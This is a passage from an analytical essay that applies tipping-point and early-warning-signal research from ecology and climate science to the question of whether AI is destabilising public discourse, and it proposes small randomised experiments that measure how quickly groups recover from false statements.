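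Other indicators may do better than the standard signals. Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical stability indicator based on autoregressive moving-average models*, fit models that predict each value from earlier values and earlier shocks. If a good fit requires going further back than usual, they take this as a sign of instability. Their indicator responded to all three kinds of tipping in a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports that neural networks predict rate-induced and noise-induced tipping better than the standard signals do. To be used on discourse, such a network would need realistic simulations of discourse to train on.

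Another check, from *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023), requires no time series. It compares the landscape before a change with the landscape after it. If the old resting place lies beyond the new hilltop, a fast enough change will tip the system. In Ritchie and Sieber's model, the hilltop is 2 from the valley floor and the valley moves by 3, so the speed of the move can tip the system. If the valley moved by only 1.5, no speed would tip it without a large shock. For discourse, the equivalent question is whether today's fact-checkers and editors could cope if the volume of AI-written text expected in five years arrived tomorrow. If they could, the speed of change is not the main danger.

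Fast change can also leave time to prevent a collapse. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes how a system can pass an ordinary threshold well before it visibly shifts. In the fold equation, if m stops just past the threshold at −0.01, x takes about 29 time units to fall from 1 to −1. Raising m again soon enough prevents this fall. However, Ritchie and colleagues show that some systems tip because someone reverses the driver too quickly. An abrupt ban on AI answers might have this effect if people had already abandoned the forums and news sites needed to replace those answers.

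### Diversity and fluctuation

Critical slowing down predicts larger fluctuations over time, whereas people who worry that AI makes everyone think alike predict less diversity. These predictions seem to conflict, but they concern different quantities. Let xᵢ be person i's error about some fact and M the average error of a large group:

dxᵢ/dt = −k·xᵢ + c·(M − xᵢ) + shared shocks + private shocks

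Evidence pulls each person back towards the truth at a rate k. Conversation, or a chatbot that everyone consults, pulls each person towards the average at a rate c. If s₀ is the strength of the shared shocks and s₁ that of the private ones, then

variance of the average over time = s₀²/(2k)

variance between people = s₁²/(2(k + c))

Private shocks cancel out in the average, and shared shocks move everyone together without changing the differences between them. With s₀ and s₁ both at 0.1, the results are:

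| | k | c | Variance of the average over time | Variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| People become more alike | 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.0010 |
| Correction slows down | 0.25 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| Both | 0.25 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.0012 |

Correction slows by the same amount in the last two rows, but diversity rises in one and falls in the other. A fall in diversity is therefore not evidence for or against slower recovery. The WildChat study measured diversity and the Twitter studies measured fluctuations over time, so their results neither support nor contradict each other.

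Diversity and fluctuation may still be linked in practice. If everyone relies on the same few AI models, fewer people may hold the independent view needed to notice an error, which would lower k. The models' mistakes would also be shared shocks rather than private ones, which would raise the variance of the average without any slowing down. Researchers should measure the two separately and decide in advance which way they expect each to move.

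### News that reaches everyone at once

The shocks in public discourse are often not small, because one election or disaster can occupy a whole country within hours.

Large shocks can make recovery look slower even if the system hasn't changed. In the fold equation with m = 1, the hilltop is 2 units from the valley floor. After a shock that pushes the ball halfway to the hilltop, the pull back per unit of distance is half what it is after a very small shock. A year with bigger scandals could therefore look like a year of declining resilience. Comparing recoveries from shocks of similar size would reduce this error.

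The shocks are also partly internal. Editors choose stories partly by how readers reacted to earlier ones, so the size of the next shock depends on the state of the discourse. The platform that supplies the data also affects the discourse, whereas a thermometer barely affects the lake it measures. The platform decides which posts people see, often using the same reactions that researchers later analyse. Surveys of people's beliefs provide a check that doesn't depend on the platform, though they are less frequent.

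Shared news does help researchers in one way. If the same false rumour reaches many towns on the same day, they can compare how quickly it fades where people use AI a lot and where they use it little. Those towns will differ in other ways too, so researchers should track how the gap in fading speed changes over many rumours.

### People who respond to the danger

Ecologists have modelled what happens to warning signals when people react to the state of the system. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human-environment systems* (Bauch et al., 2016) combines a model of a forest with a model of public support for conserving it, using data on old-growth forests in Oregon. It compares this combined model with a model of the forest alone.

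Human feedback weakened the warning signals. To see how this can happen, suppose disturbances fade at a rate k on their own, and public action adds 1 to that rate. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, variance rises tenfold without public action. With public action, the total recovery rate falls only from 2 to 1.1, and variance rises by about 80%. The weaker signal is partly correct, since the system is more stable while people keep acting. It becomes misleading if they are about to stop, for example because fact-checkers lose their funding.

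The signals in the Oregon model were also ambiguous, because they could precede either an era of conservation or the collapse of both the forest and support for conservation. In some cases the forest stayed close to collapse indefinitely, because people became complacent when it seemed safe and responded quickly when it was in danger. If public concern about false information rises and falls in the same way, an indicator could stay high for years without a collapse.

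One possible remedy is to track human behaviour as well as the state of the system. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) reviews a few models in which warning signals from human and environmental data were compared. Only the human data, such as the share of conservationists or the profits of people harvesting a resource, gave reliable warnings. For discourse, this suggests tracking how much effort people put into correcting errors as well as how many errors there are. But this evidence comes from models, and in r/place defenders became more active shortly before some images fell.

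Warning signals may also fail because AI can push discourse in two directions at once. Du Plessis and colleagues cite research in which the signals failed when drivers opposed each other. Suppose AI helps people check claims and so doubles the recovery rate k, but also leaves them less able to cope without it, which halves the distance to the hilltop. Variance would halve and autocorrelation would fall, which would suggest greater stability, but a shock half as large as before would be enough to tip the system.

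A public warning may also change what it describes. A forecast affects an ocean current only if people act on it, but a widely reported warning that trust in news is collapsing could itself reduce trust. Global Tipping Points makes a similar point about financial markets, where people who act on their own predictions may change how predictable the market is. Researchers could test an indicator fairly by sealing forecasts with fixed end dates and publishing them afterwards, although the forecasts could not protect anyone while sealed. Each forecast needs an end date because, as Du Plessis and colleagues argue, nobody can score a warning that has no time limit.

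### Lasting losses without a tipping point

Some declines would be hard to reverse even without a threshold. Suppose a country has 1,000 local newsrooms, AI summaries draw away enough readers to close 3% of the remaining newsrooms each year, and none reopens. After 20 years, 544 would remain, and the number would stay there even if the summaries disappeared. The number has no equilibrium to return to, so there is no recovery rate that could slow down. Closures would fall from 30 in the first year to about 17 in the twentieth, and random variation in yearly closures would probably shrink too.

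Skills can disappear in the same way when the people who could teach them retire, and an archive goes out of date if nobody adds to it. In each case, a simple count is a better warning than variance or autocorrelation. The best response also depends on whether there is a threshold, since the priority is then to avoid crossing it. Without one, each newsroom saved helps about as much as the one before, and acting late is still worthwhile.

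It can be hard, even in hindsight, to tell a tipping point from the loss of an institution that nobody rebuilt. In the forests of Kumaun and Garhwal in northern India, village councils used to limit woodcutting. The British colonial government replaced their rules with its own, then lifted its restrictions after protests. The old limits did not return, and rapid deforestation followed. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this as a tipping point between two social states, but the same thing could have happened if the councils had lost their authority and nobody had rebuilt it. Evidence that the breakdown began to reinforce itself past a certain level would support the tipping-point explanation.

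### One society and one history

A society, like the Atlantic circulation, has no replicates to compare it with. Someone who saw just one case from Ritchie and Sieber's model, and saw it not tip, might conclude that there had been no danger.

Smaller communities are a partial substitute, but they share news, platforms and AI models. If N communities all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

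N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent communities. With 50 communities and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Choosing communities that use different languages and different AI models would help, because their shocks should be less alike.

Global Tipping Points cites archaeological work in which variance in settlement size was a reliable indicator of societal collapse under environmental stress. This suggests that warning signals are possible in human societies, but it is weak evidence about AI because the societies studied faced different pressures.

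### Deciding what counts as worse

People disagree more about what counts as decline in public discourse than about what counts as decline in a lake. Researchers can measure a lake's oxygen without making a value judgement. Calling a low-oxygen lake "worse" requires one, but most people who use the lake would agree with it. In discourse, a fall in trust in the news is harmful if the news is accurate, but may be an improvement if it isn't. More disagreement could mean that people have stopped listening to evidence or that they have started to question a shared mistake.

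Abrupt shifts in belief can be beneficial. In the 1970s, scientists showed that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer. Public concern led to boycotts and national bans, which raised awareness and increased pressure for an international ban. Farahbakhsh and colleagues present this as a series of tipping events. An indicator that detected instability in public opinion might have raised an alarm while society was correcting a serious error.

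Measuring how quickly false claims disappear avoids some of these disputes, but somebody still has to decide which claims are false. If a government made that decision, it could label posts that contradict its own false statements as false, delete them within an hour, and appear to have an excellent recovery time. Researchers could limit themselves to claims that good evidence later settled, and ask people with opposing politics to agree beforehand on the rules for choosing them. They should also record how long people reject true claims. These methods would measure factual error and not discourse as a whole, because they leave out much of what people value in public debate, such as fairness or openness to new ideas.

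### Measuring recovery directly

Recovery time remains useful even if discourse has no fold. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes how quickly a system recovers from how large a disturbance it can endure without shifting to another state. Early-warning researchers try to infer the size of that disturbance from the speed of recovery. Without a fold, that inference fails, but slow recovery is still harmful. If 1,000 people believe a false claim and their number halves every 5 days, they spend about 7,200 person-days believing it. If it halves every 10 days, the total doubles.

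Small experiments could measure this directly. Researchers would recruit groups whose members agree in advance that some of what they read may be false, and randomly assign half of the groups to use an AI assistant. Every member would read a harmless false statement, such as the wrong opening date for a local bridge. The next day, the researchers would send the correction to one member of each group, and a week later test how many members still believed the false statement. Testing groups matters because the models of polarisation showed that a person may recover easily in circumstances where a group does not.

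The experiment need not be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who still believe the false statement, the researchers would need about 385 people with the assistant and 385 without it if everyone's answers were independent. But members of a group influence each other. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the researchers would need about twice as many people, or 38 groups with the assistant and 38 without it.

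Repeating the experiment every six months with new statements of similar difficulty would show whether recovery was slowing. The comparison would still be valid if AI changed quickly between rounds, and both sets of groups would experience the same news.

A small disturbance would not show how large a shock a group could withstand. To learn something about this limit, the researchers could repeat the false statement more often, or give the correction to fewer members of larger groups, and see whether the groups eventually fail to recover. They could then give everyone the correction, which is not possible when a whole society fails to recover.
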